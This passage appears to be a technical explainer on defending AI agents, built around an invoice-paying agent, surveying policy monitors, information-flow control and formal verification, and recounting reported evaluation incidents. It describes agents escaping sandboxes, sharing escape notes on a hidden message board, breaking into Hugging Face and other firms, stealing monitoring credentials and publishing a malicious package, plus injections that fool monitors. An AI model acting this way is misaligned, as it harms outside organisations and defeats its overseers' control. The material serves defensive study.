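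This matters because developers keep finding serious bugs outside the proofs. In July 2026, they fixed one that could let a malicious virtual machine and its monitor run code in the kernel, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026). The bug was in an unverified version for Intel-type processors. The Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that a later audit led to more security fixes, including some in a newer version of Microkit than the one Alhindi used. Anthropic had reported a number of the problems.

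The agents also depend on a *relay*, a program outside seL4 that adds the API key to each request, sends it to the model provider and returns the reply. Alhindi trusts the relay, and notes that it can't call tools or reach other agents directly. But every agent acts on the replies it delivers, so an attacker who took over the relay could tell the approval agent to approve a false invoice and the payment agent to pay it. Each call would be within the agent's permissions, and dividing the two jobs would no longer protect the firm. Moving the relay into a virtual machine on seL4, as Alhindi proposes, would let the kernel control its network access but wouldn't remove the need to trust it.

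The check before boot works only for teams whose members and links never change. Microkit allows at most 63 protection domains, which is enough for an accounts office but not for an agent that creates helpers as it works. seL4 can create programs and revoke capabilities while running, and researchers at UNSW Sydney are building a platform called Carrels for workloads that change like this. The check would then have to cover each change instead of one fixed file.

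Alhindi expects the kernel's checks to take far less time than waiting for the model, but didn't measure speed because timings on an emulator wouldn't reflect real hardware. The extra development work is a bigger drawback. Most agent frameworks can't run directly in a protection domain, so Alhindi wrote the agents' loop in MicroPython, a small version of Python, and the tools in C. A firm could instead run an existing framework in a Linux virtual machine on seL4 and keep each tool in its own domain. The kernel would still control access to the bank, but it wouldn't separate agents that share the virtual machine.

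## What can stop an agent from misusing access it was given?

In Alhindi's experiments, an agent that held only the permissions its task required could still pay an attacker, because the task required permission to make payments. Suppose an attacker takes over a supplier's mailbox and sends the invoice agent a bill for $1,200, payable to account 777 instead of account 555, which the firm has on record for that supplier. The agent calls `send_money` with account 777. The kernel allows the connection to the bank, and the payment order carries a valid signature.

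A *monitor* between the agent and its tools has more information, because it receives the tool's name and arguments. It could block the payment because 777 isn't on a list of approved accounts, because the number came from an email, or because nothing earlier in the run links 777 to the supplier.

### Rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a monitor that checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool under conditions on its arguments. The firm might write:

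allow `send_money` when account ∈ {555, 556} and amount ≤ 5,000.

Progent first applies the rules that forbid calls, then the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. The payment to 777 matches none, so Progent blocks it. The agent receives an error message with the reason for the refusal and an instruction to continue with the user's task. The wording of the email doesn't affect this check, which uses only the call.

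A fixed list works for a firm that knows its suppliers, but not for a request such as "do what Alice's email asks", where the permissions the agent needs depend on the email. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as tool results arrive.

A hostile email could influence those proposals, so an automatic solver compares each one with the current policy. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a change from P to P′ takes effect automatically only when

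A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Lowering the payment limit to $2,000 meets this condition. Adding account 777 doesn't, because the new policy would allow a payment that the old one blocked. Any such expansion needs approval, either from a person or from a setting the owner chose beforehand.

With GPT-4o and no defence, 39.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 70.3% on ASB, another benchmark for prompt injection. Progent cut those rates to 1.0% and 3.9%, and agents completed about as many tasks as before. However, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion in these tests to imitate a careless user, so the solver's comparison blocked nothing. The low rates suggest that GPT-4o, which also wrote the policies, rarely proposed the permissions an attacker wanted. On AgentDojo, the policy written from the user's request alone had already cut the success rate to 2.5%.

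*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may cause Progent to loosen its own limits. The solver prevents this from going unnoticed, but that only helps if someone then refuses the bad expansion. Progent also can't stop an attack that uses only allowed calls, such as a false $4,000 invoice from a listed supplier. It doesn't check the text an agent writes to its user either.

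### Tracking where the account number came from

*Information-flow control* labels data and carries the labels along as programs copy and combine the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that uses two kinds of label. An integrity label records whether data is trusted, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. When data is combined, trusted and untrusted data become untrusted, and public and secret data become secret.

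The simplest way to apply these labels to an agent is to give its whole conversation one label. Once the agent reads an email, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the monitor blocks all later payments. This would stop the payment to 777, but also every legitimate payment, because all the invoices arrive by email.

FIDES avoids some of this by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. The invoice agent could work like this:

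1. FIDES stores the supplier's email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
2. The model asks a separate, *quarantined* model for the order number. The quarantined model reads the email but has no tools, and FIDES forces its answer into a fixed format, in this case a whole number.
3. The firm's policy accepts a whole number from this source, since it can't contain a sentence of instructions.
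4. The agent looks up the order in the firm's records, finds account 555 and pays it.

If the agent instead copies the account number from the email into `send_money`, that argument keeps its untrusted label and the monitor refuses the call. A hostile invoice could still cite another supplier's order number, so the agent should also check that the invoice's supplier and amount match the order.

Hiding text works best for tasks that Costa and colleagues call *data independent*, in which the same sequence of tool calls works whatever the data contains. Forwarding the latest invoice to an accountant is one example. Completing a to-do list is not data independent, because the agent has to read the list to know which tools to call.

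With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With policy checks on, it completed more tasks than a basic agent, by 8% with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. With the checks off, it completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the basic agent because hiding and revealing text made the work harder. Attacks also succeeded without the checks, so hiding text was not enough by itself to stop them.

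CaMeL, another design from 2025, separates planning from untrusted text more strictly. A planning model writes the tool calls as a program in a restricted form of Python, and a monitor checks where the data in each call came from. For the $1,200 bill, the program might extract an account number from the email and pass it to `send_money`. The monitor would refuse the call or ask the user, because the number came from an email.

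*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that some features of Python, such as exceptions and types that can change while a program runs, make it hard to prove where information can flow. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the CaMeL configurations in a later benchmark, AgentDyn, had zero utility on tasks that change as the agent works.

### Rules over earlier actions

A monitor can also check a payment against what happened before it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two runs that make the same three calls: read the inbox, get past transactions, and send money. The payee's account appears among the past transactions in the legitimate run, but only in the text of an email in the attacked run.

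Their rule for telling the two apart is

□ ∀p. transfer(p) → ◆ known(p).

The symbol □ means "at every point in the run", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Whenever the agent transfers money to payee p, an earlier event must have established p as known. The rule would flag the payment to 777. Checking a run against a formula like this is called *runtime verification*.

In October 2026, Kekatos and colleagues published tests of such rules on recorded runs from earlier benchmarks. They first tested five general rules that require approval before actions such as deleting files, moving money or sending data, then narrower rules that require a known payee or contact. The AgentDojo results below come from GPT-4o with no other defence.

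| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Honest runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the five general rules, all settings | 70.1% | 29.3% |
| Approval before a transfer, banking only | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Known payee, banking only | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| Approval before sending data, office work only | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Known contact, office work only | 39.2% | 10.9% |

AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals because the user gives one instruction and has no further turn. The approval rule for transfers therefore flagged every transfer, as a simple keyword search would have done. The known-payee rule did better because it used the run's history. There were only 25 honest GPT-4o banking runs, but the improvement also appeared across 700 honest banking runs from all the recorded models, where the known-payee rule removed 75 false alarms and added none.

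A monitor that stops a quarter of legitimate banking runs is too disruptive to use without review. The general rules also fired before the harmful call in only 52.4% of successful attacks. They fired only at that call in 17.7% and never in 29.9%.

An attacker who knows the rule can try to make payee 777 look familiar. One line planted in the text the agent read, formatted like an account record, made the known-payee rule miss 94% of the attacked runs it had flagged before. The planted line never worked after the rule was changed to count a payee as known only if the name came back from a lookup the agent had made. The change didn't affect the detection rate or the false alarm rate. A test without an attacker would have rated the two versions of the rule equally good. The fix doesn't protect against someone who controls the lookup tool.

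The recordings also lack timestamps, so Kekatos and colleagues had to write their own logs to try rules such as "the user must have consented within 24 hours". And replaying recordings can't show how an agent would respond to a refusal.

### Which payments count as an attack?

The three kinds of check give different results for some payments. In the comparison below, the argument rule allows payments of up to $5,000 to listed accounts, the origin rule requires the account to come from the firm's records, and the history rule allows one payment per order.

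| Payment | Argument rule | Origin rule | History rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,200 to account 777, from the email | Refuses | Refuses | Allows |
| A second payment for the same order, to account 555 | Allows | Allows | Refuses |
| First payment to a genuine new supplier | Refuses until someone lists the account | Refuses until someone records the account | Allows |
| A false $1,200 invoice that cites a real, unpaid order | Allows | Allows | Allows |

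All three rules together do not stop the last payment. To stop it, the firm would need evidence from outside the agent, such as confirmation from the warehouse that the goods arrived.

Each rule also depends on someone deciding what the agent should be allowed to do. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, November 2026) instead compares the agent with an imaginary *reference agent* that follows the same plan under the same monitor and reads the same kinds of text, but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. An agent has *relative integrity* if an attacker can only make it do things that the reference agent could also do given the same trusted inputs.

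More precisely, let T(r) be the trusted inputs in a run r, and let TE(r) be its trusted inputs and effects in order. Effects include payments, messages and deletions. Suppose that two runs of the real agent have

T(r₁) = T(r₂) but TE(r₁) ≠ TE(r₂).

Something other than the trusted inputs must have changed what the agent did. Relative integrity requires the reference agent to have runs that match TE(r₁) and TE(r₂), though it may read different untrusted text in those runs.

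Dongol applies this to an agent asked to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice also contains an instruction to send Mallory £1,000, obeying it violates relative integrity, because the reference agent never makes two payments. Deleting Bob's email is also a violation, because the reference agent never does that. But if the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, obeying it is not a violation, because the reference agent would have made the same payment if the invoice had listed Mallory as the payee.

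The payment to 777 results from a mistake in the plan, which pays whatever account the invoice gives, so by this definition it isn't a failure to resist injection either. Taking the account from the firm's records would correct the mistake, but training a model to ignore hidden instructions wouldn't.

The definition covers effects but not leaks, so Dongol pairs it with an existing test for leaks. A system can pass both tests and still be unsafe. Suppose a support agent uses a model to check whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and an attacker writes "you have verified me". If this passes the check, the same email can unlock every customer's order details. Each release on its own looks like a response to an honest request, but no single email would get the reference agent to release two customers' details. The agent therefore fails Dongol's strictest property, *relative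 robustness*. Comparing the credential in ordinary code instead of with a model fixes the flaw.

Dongol proved these verdicts in Isabelle/HOL for simplified models of agents, not for deployed software. The verdicts still help in choosing defences. Removing the right to pay as soon as the agent reads untrusted text satisfies all three properties, but stops the agent from paying the bill. A list of approved payees lets the agent pay the bill and blocks payments to anyone not on the list, though an injection could still cause a second payment to someone on it.

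### What can proofs about a monitor establish?

A monitor's decision procedure, or *engine*, may apply its rules incorrectly, the policy may allow something its owner meant to forbid, or the software around the engine may misreport what the agent is doing. Ruling out each failure requires separate evidence, and three systems from 2026 provide different parts of it.

#### Tether

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) deals with agents that run shell commands. A command such as `python report.py` reveals little about its effects, since the script might read the payroll file and upload it. Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system, records its system calls and holds its network requests at a proxy. It infers *abstract actions*, such as `copy` or `uploadNet`, from these records and checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether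 makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

A simplified rule for uploads is

on `uploadNet(src, dest)`: allow if label(src) ⊑ Public, else deny,

where ⊑ means "no more restricted than". Suppose the payroll file has the label Sensitive and `report.txt` has the label Public:

1. The agent uploads `report.txt`. Tether allows it.
2. The agent copies the payroll file over `report.txt`. Tether allows this too, but changes the label of `report.txt` to Sensitive.
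3. The agent repeats the command from step 1. Tether now refuses it.

Passing the data through more files wouldn't help, because each copy inherits the label.

Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy language inside Lean, so the engine runs the same definitions that the proofs use. They proved, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal, and that a refused action leaves the labels unchanged.

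A policy needs its own proof. Its owner describes a bad state, such as secret data entering the agent's context, and then has to prove that

for every finite sequence of actions a, the state after a is not bad.

The proof is by induction. It shows that the starting state is safe and that every action the policy allows in a safe state leads to another safe state. A language model drafts the proof and Lean checks it. If the policy is flawed, the model can search for a sequence of actions that reaches an unsafe state. Seven safety properties have been proved this way for a policy with 24 rules.

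None of these proofs shows that Tether infers the right actions. If it misses one way of copying a file, the copy gets the wrong label and the engine makes a decision that is correct only for that label. The team looked for such gaps with randomly generated workflows and an attacking agent, whose success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions. Tether also relies on the operating system's kernel, the tracing software, the proxy and Lean.

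On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and stopped 4.7% of 1,590 honest runs. In Claude Code's Auto Mode, a language model reviews commands. By default, Auto Mode caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the honest runs. When the researchers gave it their policy, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and stopped 3.5% of the honest runs.

The comparison leaves out background processes, database queries and attacks that can be recognised only by reading the content, such as harmful code in a file the agent may edit. The policy was also refined using benchmark runs, so new tasks could produce more false alarms. For the invoice agent, Tether would be more useful against theft of the payroll file than against the payment to 777, because false and honest payments go to the same bank and both follow from an untrusted email.

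#### Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, August 2026) focuses on permissions that run out. In its main example, an agent may send a report once, to an address from a designated directory. The firm could write a similar policy that lets the agent make one payment, and only to an account taken from the account field of a lookup in the supplier records. This would rule out account 777. A failed attempt would still use up the permission, because the bank might have made the payment before the connection broke.

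Loosening a limit like this can block honest work. Suppose the agent's list of permissions allows one payment to supplier B, then one payment to supplier A, and the monitor uses the first permission that fits. The firm then widens the first permission to cover either supplier. If the agent pays A first, it uses up the widened permission, so it can pay A again but can no longer pay B.

Agenra can prove that a revised policy still allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed. The proof matches each use of an old permission with a use of a new one and shows that the two sets of usage counts continue to correspond. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 revisions to test this. Agenra certified all 21 that preserved honest work and none of the 30 that broke it. A certified revision can still be unsafe. For example, raising the limit from one payment to two preserves all honest work but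 also allows a duplicate payment.

The Lean functions in the proofs make the live decisions. However, the researchers list many parts that users still have to trust:

- the Python code that translates the policy and passes calls to Lean
- Lean's compiler and runtime
- the declared effects of each tool and the labels on each source
- the filters that remove private data
- the people or programs that issue approvals.

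The proofs also assume that the agent makes one call at a time. The boundary around the monitor relies on Python object identity, which doesn't confine arbitrary Python code, so if the invoice agent runs scripts, the firm needs to run them in a separate process or sandbox.

#### OpenShell

OpenShell, the sandbox software described earlier, includes a *policy prover*, which, according to Nvidia, uses formal logic to verify which permissions a policy grants. OpenShell's supervisor can allow reading but block writing through the same web interface, so the firm might want to confirm that its policy lets the agent read the list of payees but not change it.

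As Sistla and colleagues explain, OpenShell uses the Z3 solver to check whether one policy's permissions contain another's, and this check evaluates one action at a time. It can't establish that an agent will never read the payroll file and later upload a copy, because that depends on the order of several actions.

| | The engine | The policy | The running system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | Lean proofs about how rules combine and how refusals work | Lean proofs over action sequences of any length | Tests of how it infers actions, but no proof |
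| Agenra | Lean proofs about the functions that make live decisions | Proofs that revisions preserve honest work, and limited searches for forbidden actions | Trust in the Python layer, tools and labels |
| OpenShell | Outside the solver's check | Solver checks of single actions | Outside the solver's check |

### Are these checks practical?

Security policies are hard to write. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux took about five years to develop. Shivakumar and colleagues made a mistake even in a short example, where their policy required the report to come from a filter that removes private fields but didn't require the filter's input to be the right report. An attacker's text could therefore pass through the filter and use up the one permitted message. They needed another rule to prevent this.

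AI can draft policies, and solvers can check them. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) introduced a tool in August that uses the Z3 solver to prove properties of rules written in Google's Common Expression Language. Google is concerned that an AI agent may write a policy that passes every test but fails on an input nobody tried. Someone still has to state what the policy should guarantee. That is manageable for the invoice agent, because "pay only accounts in the supplier records" is short and the agent has few tools. It is much harder for a general assistant whose owner can't list its tasks.

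Even an accurate monitor may block too much useful work. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's results would stop about 47 other runs for each real attack. Some of those refusals would be justified. In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file when the task didn't call for it. Another 17 came from commands, such as a search through every folder, that opened secret files incidentally. A refusal also doesn't have to end the task, since Progent's error message lets the agent try another way. Delaying some invoices may be acceptable in a payment system, but the same rate of refusals could make people turn the monitor off for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands.

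Incorrect labels cause a different problem: the monitor enforces the wrong rule without any sign of trouble. Kekatos and colleagues sorted tools by keywords in their names and classified 47 of 54 correctly. An early version treated "ack", short for "acknowledge", as a sign of approval, so it matched the names of tools for Slack.

Labelling data by its source is more reliable than judging each message, but it depends on the trusted sources being trustworthy. In Alhindi's accounts office, a hostile email sometimes got the coordinator to change a supplier's account in the list of payees. A later lookup would then return the attacker's account as trusted data, and the origin rule would allow the payment. The firm therefore has to protect changes to supplier records at least as carefully as payments.

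A person still has to make some decisions, such as those involving new suppliers or changed accounts. People approve requests too readily, so one remedy is to ask them less often. In Progent's AgentDojo tests, only 6% of policy updates would have needed approval. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent harness that lets agents take actions it can undo or has confined in advance, and sends the rest to review. The paper includes a proof in Lean that, under the default settings, a tool can skip review only if its effects are reversible or confined. In review, a second model without tools first looks for a safer way to do the job. If there isn't one, a person decides after seeing the action's effect instead of a line of code.

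The scope of an approval also matters. In Dongol's models, letting the user approve the next use of a tool fails all three security properties, because an injection can change what the agent does with the tool. Approving one exact call satisfies them, provided that the agent's model eventually stops following injected instructions.

Jiang and colleagues' system, PerMIT, shows the user the exact value that would reach a sensitive tool and asks for approval. They proved in Lean that untrusted text in the agent's memory can affect its behaviour only through what the system displays and the decisions that follow. But each approval covers a value and a tool, not a whole payment. If the user approves account 777 for a $50 bill and, separately, $9,000 for another supplier, the agent could later send $9,000 to account 777 without asking again. For payments, the firm should require approval of the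 account, amount and order together.

The owner also needs information that the attacker didn't supply. A screen can show her that the money will go to account 777, but not who controls that account. To find out, she could phone the supplier at the number in the firm's records, not the one in the email.

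## Why do stacks with several layers still fail?

Every layer of an agent's stack misses some attacks, so engineers combine several and hope that one catches what another misses. How well this works depends on whether the layers fail independently.

### The arithmetic of independence

Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, an attack gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Now suppose that all three rely on one component, such as a kernel, and that 1% of attacks defeat this component and every layer with it. If n layers each miss a share m of the other attacks, and a share s of attacks defeats the shared component, the total that gets through is

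s + (1 − s)mⁿ.

With these numbers, the stack fails about 1.1% of the time, eleven times as often as before. A fourth layer would lower that only to 1.01%, while halving the shared component's failure rate would lower it to about 0.6%.

Layers can also fail together without sharing a component, because an attacker who is good at beating one is often good at beating the others. Suppose a stack has three layers, and one attack in ten comes from a skilled attacker who gets past each layer 91% of the time, while the rest come from attackers who get past each layer 1% of the time. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but about 7.5% get past all three, compared with 0.1% if the layers failed independently. Testing the layers one at a time wouldn't reveal this.

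These calculations treat each attack as a single attempt. An agent that can retry thousands of times, or learn from other agents' attempts, needs only one attempt to succeed.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents taking the test escaped their environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running an unreleased research model did most of this, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

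Each test run had its own container, and network rules were supposed to keep it off the internet. The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI ran an internal copy of Artifactory, a package service that could download from the internet for them. A security tool monitored the network. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had turned off the safeguards it uses in its products.

| Control | What happened |
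|---|---|
| Sandboxes | On July 9, two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machines that held their sandboxes |
| Outbound network rules | They refused one of these agents a connection to the internet, but the agent then got out through the package service |
| Repairs to the package service, July 5–6 | They closed the known routes, but agents were back on the internet by July 8 and had administrator access again by July 13 |
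| Security monitoring | It raised alerts on June 27 and July 5, before the intrusion, and on July 19, after it |

The package service was the shared component. Every container that installed software had to reach it, so the network rules had to allow it. The service could also reach the internet, and many workloads used the same credential for it. Agents in separate containers could therefore leave each other notes there without exploiting any flaw, and the notes grew into a message board. Once one agent found a way out, others could read how it had done so. OpenAI removed the shared credential during the July repairs, but agents soon found a way to exchange notes without it.

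On July 19, agents used a recently disclosed Linux flaw to take over a machine in OpenAI's research infrastructure. They then read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. Because those credentials were stored with the others, one theft could endanger both prevention and detection.

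### Why the early alerts didn't stop the tests

In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. On June 27, responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents, but the on-call staff decided the test could continue. On July 5, after heavy agent activity had crashed the package service, responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, and OpenAI repaired it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on July 7.

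An alert prevents attacks only if a person or program acts on it in time. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people who led the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the flaws they had found, but the agents still had the same reasons to look for more. Staff didn't begin stopping the tests until July 19, almost a week after the intrusion into Hugging Face had ended.

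OpenAI also has monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it improved them with hindsight from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI concluded that each security goal needs "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls", covering prevention, detection and limiting the damage. It removed Artifactory from the environment where the agents ran and now requires virtual machines for high-risk code. It is also adding two separate layers of network isolation, one around each sandbox and one across the wider cluster. Another change it is making will stop compromised services from changing their own network limits. For the most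 severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The second network layer is probably more valuable than the virtual machines, since agents had already taken control of virtual machines during the incident. But the two network layers will be independent only if different credentials control them, and even then an attack through a service that both allow would get past both. Hugging Face also changed its response so that a severe alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

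Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped investigate the incident from outside. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), she calls focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months. A better model gets better at beating every software layer at once, which is the skilled-attacker problem. Training and instructing models not to attack would add a different kind of layer. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, its production harness and system prompt made agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. That helps against a model that cheats, but the invoice agent also has to withstand emails written to change its instructions.

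The investigation was also not fully independent. Cotra and two colleagues had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the intrusion. They don't believe that agent deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

### Anthropic's test incidents

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth, from January, which its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

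All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test machines connected. Claude therefore didn't have to break out of anything. Neither company knew about the open connection until the July review, and the two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed the intrusions.

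Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on one layer, the configuration of the environment. The false statement in the prompts also weakened the model's own judgement as a possible safeguard, because it gave Claude a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than model failures, but by September it had concluded that the models were also reckless and biased towards believing they were in a simulation. When researchers reran parts of the most serious incident with stronger evidence that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 generally continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

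Anthropic later checked which of its monitors would have caught the incidents and found that its new live monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that review a model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A monitor that gets its facts from the model can repeat the model's mistake. A network log would have recorded the connection to a public address regardless of the model's reasoning.

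Anthropic now asks its testing partners to verify isolation before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. Prompts should also state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because an instruction still applies when the configuration is wrong.

Partners should also confirm that each task has a solution, since agents often look elsewhere for one when a task is impossible. OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI says it will review its own outside partners' isolation, credentials, monitoring and rules for stopping tests.

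### Files that leave the sandbox

Sometimes every layer works as designed and an attack still succeeds through a gap between two of them. Suppose the invoice agent can write only to one folder, and a hostile email gets it to save a spreadsheet containing a macro (a small program) in that folder. If the owner's accounting software opens the spreadsheet and runs the macro, the attacker's code runs with the owner's permissions. The kernel correctly allowed the write, and nothing broke out of the sandbox.

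In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) report that almost all the boundary failures they found in four coding agents worked this way, with a trusted program outside the sandbox acting on something the agent had written. The firm can avoid the problem by having the agent return its results in a format that can't contain code, such as plain rows of numbers. If that isn't possible, the program that opens the file needs a sandbox at least as strict as the agent's.

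### Changes between the check and the action

A check can be correct when a program makes it and out of date when another program relies on it. Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. For example:

1. The approval screen looks up supplier B and shows account 555.
2. The owner approves a payment to supplier B.
3. A hijacked agent changes supplier B's account to 777.
4. The payment tool looks up supplier B and pays account 777.

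The owner approved a name that later pointed to a different account. Locking the account and amount at approval prevents this, as it did in Alhindi's accounts office. Alternatively, the payment tool can repeat the check and make the payment in one operation that no other program can interrupt.

Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, traces these flaws to a broader habit of checking authorisation once and trusting it from then on. An agent may read a tool's description when it first connects and keep trusting the tool after the server's owner changes it. A user's approval of a plugin may also carry over to every later version.

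Defences against these flaws are still weak for agents. Rashidi describes a 66-task benchmark in which three defences, including prompt rewriting and monitoring for changes, together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. A payment tool can do better because it has only a few values to recheck.

### Services outside every boundary

Programs inside a sandbox need proxies, update channels and plugin sources, which usually lie outside it. An attacker who controls one of these can send hostile code or data through a connection that every layer allows. During the incident at OpenAI, an agent replaced a trusted container image in the package service's cache with its own version. If another test had loaded the image, the agent's code would have started inside that test's container without having to break in. OpenAI found no evidence that any test loaded it.

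One of Anthropic's incidents exposed outsiders to the same risk. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them was a scanner that a security company used to check packages for malware. Claude used credentials from the scanner to get further into the company's systems.

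Tool servers can also carry risks from the start. Rashidi cites a study of 1,899 open-source Model Context Protocol servers that found ordinary security flaws in 7.2% and signs of hostile instructions in the tool descriptions of 5.5%.

If the invoice agent's harness, payment monitor and signer share a library, a hostile update to it could compromise all three. The firm can specify the exact version and digest of each library and plugin, and review changes before accepting them. But it should install signed kernel security fixes quickly, because attackers can use a published flaw until the fix is in place, as the agents at OpenAI did.

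### Why nobody can calculate the combined risk

To apply the arithmetic to a real stack, the firm would need to know how often its layers fail together, which published research rarely measures. Rashidi's July 2026 review covers 39 papers on the security of agents' execution environments and sorts them into 17 categories. Five of the papers propose ways to isolate agents and six propose ways to control their access, but none compares the two approaches on a shared benchmark. The papers on check-then-use flaws and those on the Model Context Protocol don't cite each other, even though some of the attacks they describe exploit the same kind of gap.

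Multiplying the failure rates from separate papers would therefore assume that the layers fail independently, which nobody has tested. The rates may also be too low, because most researchers test their own defences with attacks they designed themselves. One study in the review instead collected 1,709 real lists of forbidden commands from GitHub and found that between 69.0% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

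Rashidi also criticises the field for assuming that policy writers make no mistakes. Newer work, including Sistla and colleagues' proofs about policies, has begun to address this. The review's search wasn't exhaustive, so it may have missed some comparisons between defences.

### How to audit a stack

Even without failure rates, the firm can find out which of its defences depend on the same things:

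1. For each threat class, name the component that enforces the boundary. If there isn't one, write "none".
2. List what that component trusts, including administrator accounts, shared credentials, settings files and sources of updates.
3. Assume that the component has failed, and list the other defences that would fail with it. Then do the same for everything it trusts.
4. List every file, record and message the agent can write, and find out which programs later act on them.
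5. For each check, work out what could change before the action it permits.

Suppose the firm rents a whole server. The agent runs there in a container and opens attachments in a microVM. A proxy on the same server adds the bank credential, and a signer there signs payment orders.

| Threat class | Enforcing component | What it trusts | What else fails with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach | Kernel permissions and the container's folder list | The host's kernel and whoever wrote the settings | The attachment sandbox, if the kernel is at fault |
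| Escape | The microVM that opens attachments | The host's kernel and the processor | The agent's container, the proxy and the signer |
| Forgery | The bank's signature check | The firm's signing key | The owner's approvals, if the same key signs them |
| Host attack | None | The hosting company | Every defence on the server |
| Side channel | Sole use of the server, which keeps other customers' code away | The hosting company | The signature check, if an attachment's code can infer the key |
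| Misuse of granted access | The list of approved payees | The firm's supplier records | The approval screen, if it uses the same records |

The container and the microVM both depend on the host's kernel, and an attacker who took it over could also reach the bank credential and the signing key. Moving the proxy and signer to another machine, with a different administrator account, would help more than adding another sandbox to the same server. The approved list and the approval screen both depend on the supplier records, so a phone call to the supplier is a better second check than another screen.

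The firm can also ask its bank to set a daily payment limit. The bank enforces the limit on its own computers, so it still holds if the whole server fails, provided that nobody can raise it using credentials stored on that server. The limit won't stop a fraudulent payment below it, but it caps each day's loss.

An audit on paper can miss a setting that doesn't work as expected. Anthropic advises testers to have the model try to escape its sandbox before a cybersecurity evaluation. It says this test should run without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. For the invoice agent, a short script run from inside its container is enough. The script tries to open the payroll file, contact an unlisted website and pay a cent to an unlisted account, and all three attempts should fail. The firm should run it before each batch of invoices and after every change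 to the server, since OpenAI warns that several unrelated changes can combine to open a gap.

The firm should also test its response by triggering a false alarm and timing how long it takes to cut off the agent's ability to pay. The person who responds needs a way to suspend payments at the bank, because a stop command might not work on a compromised server.
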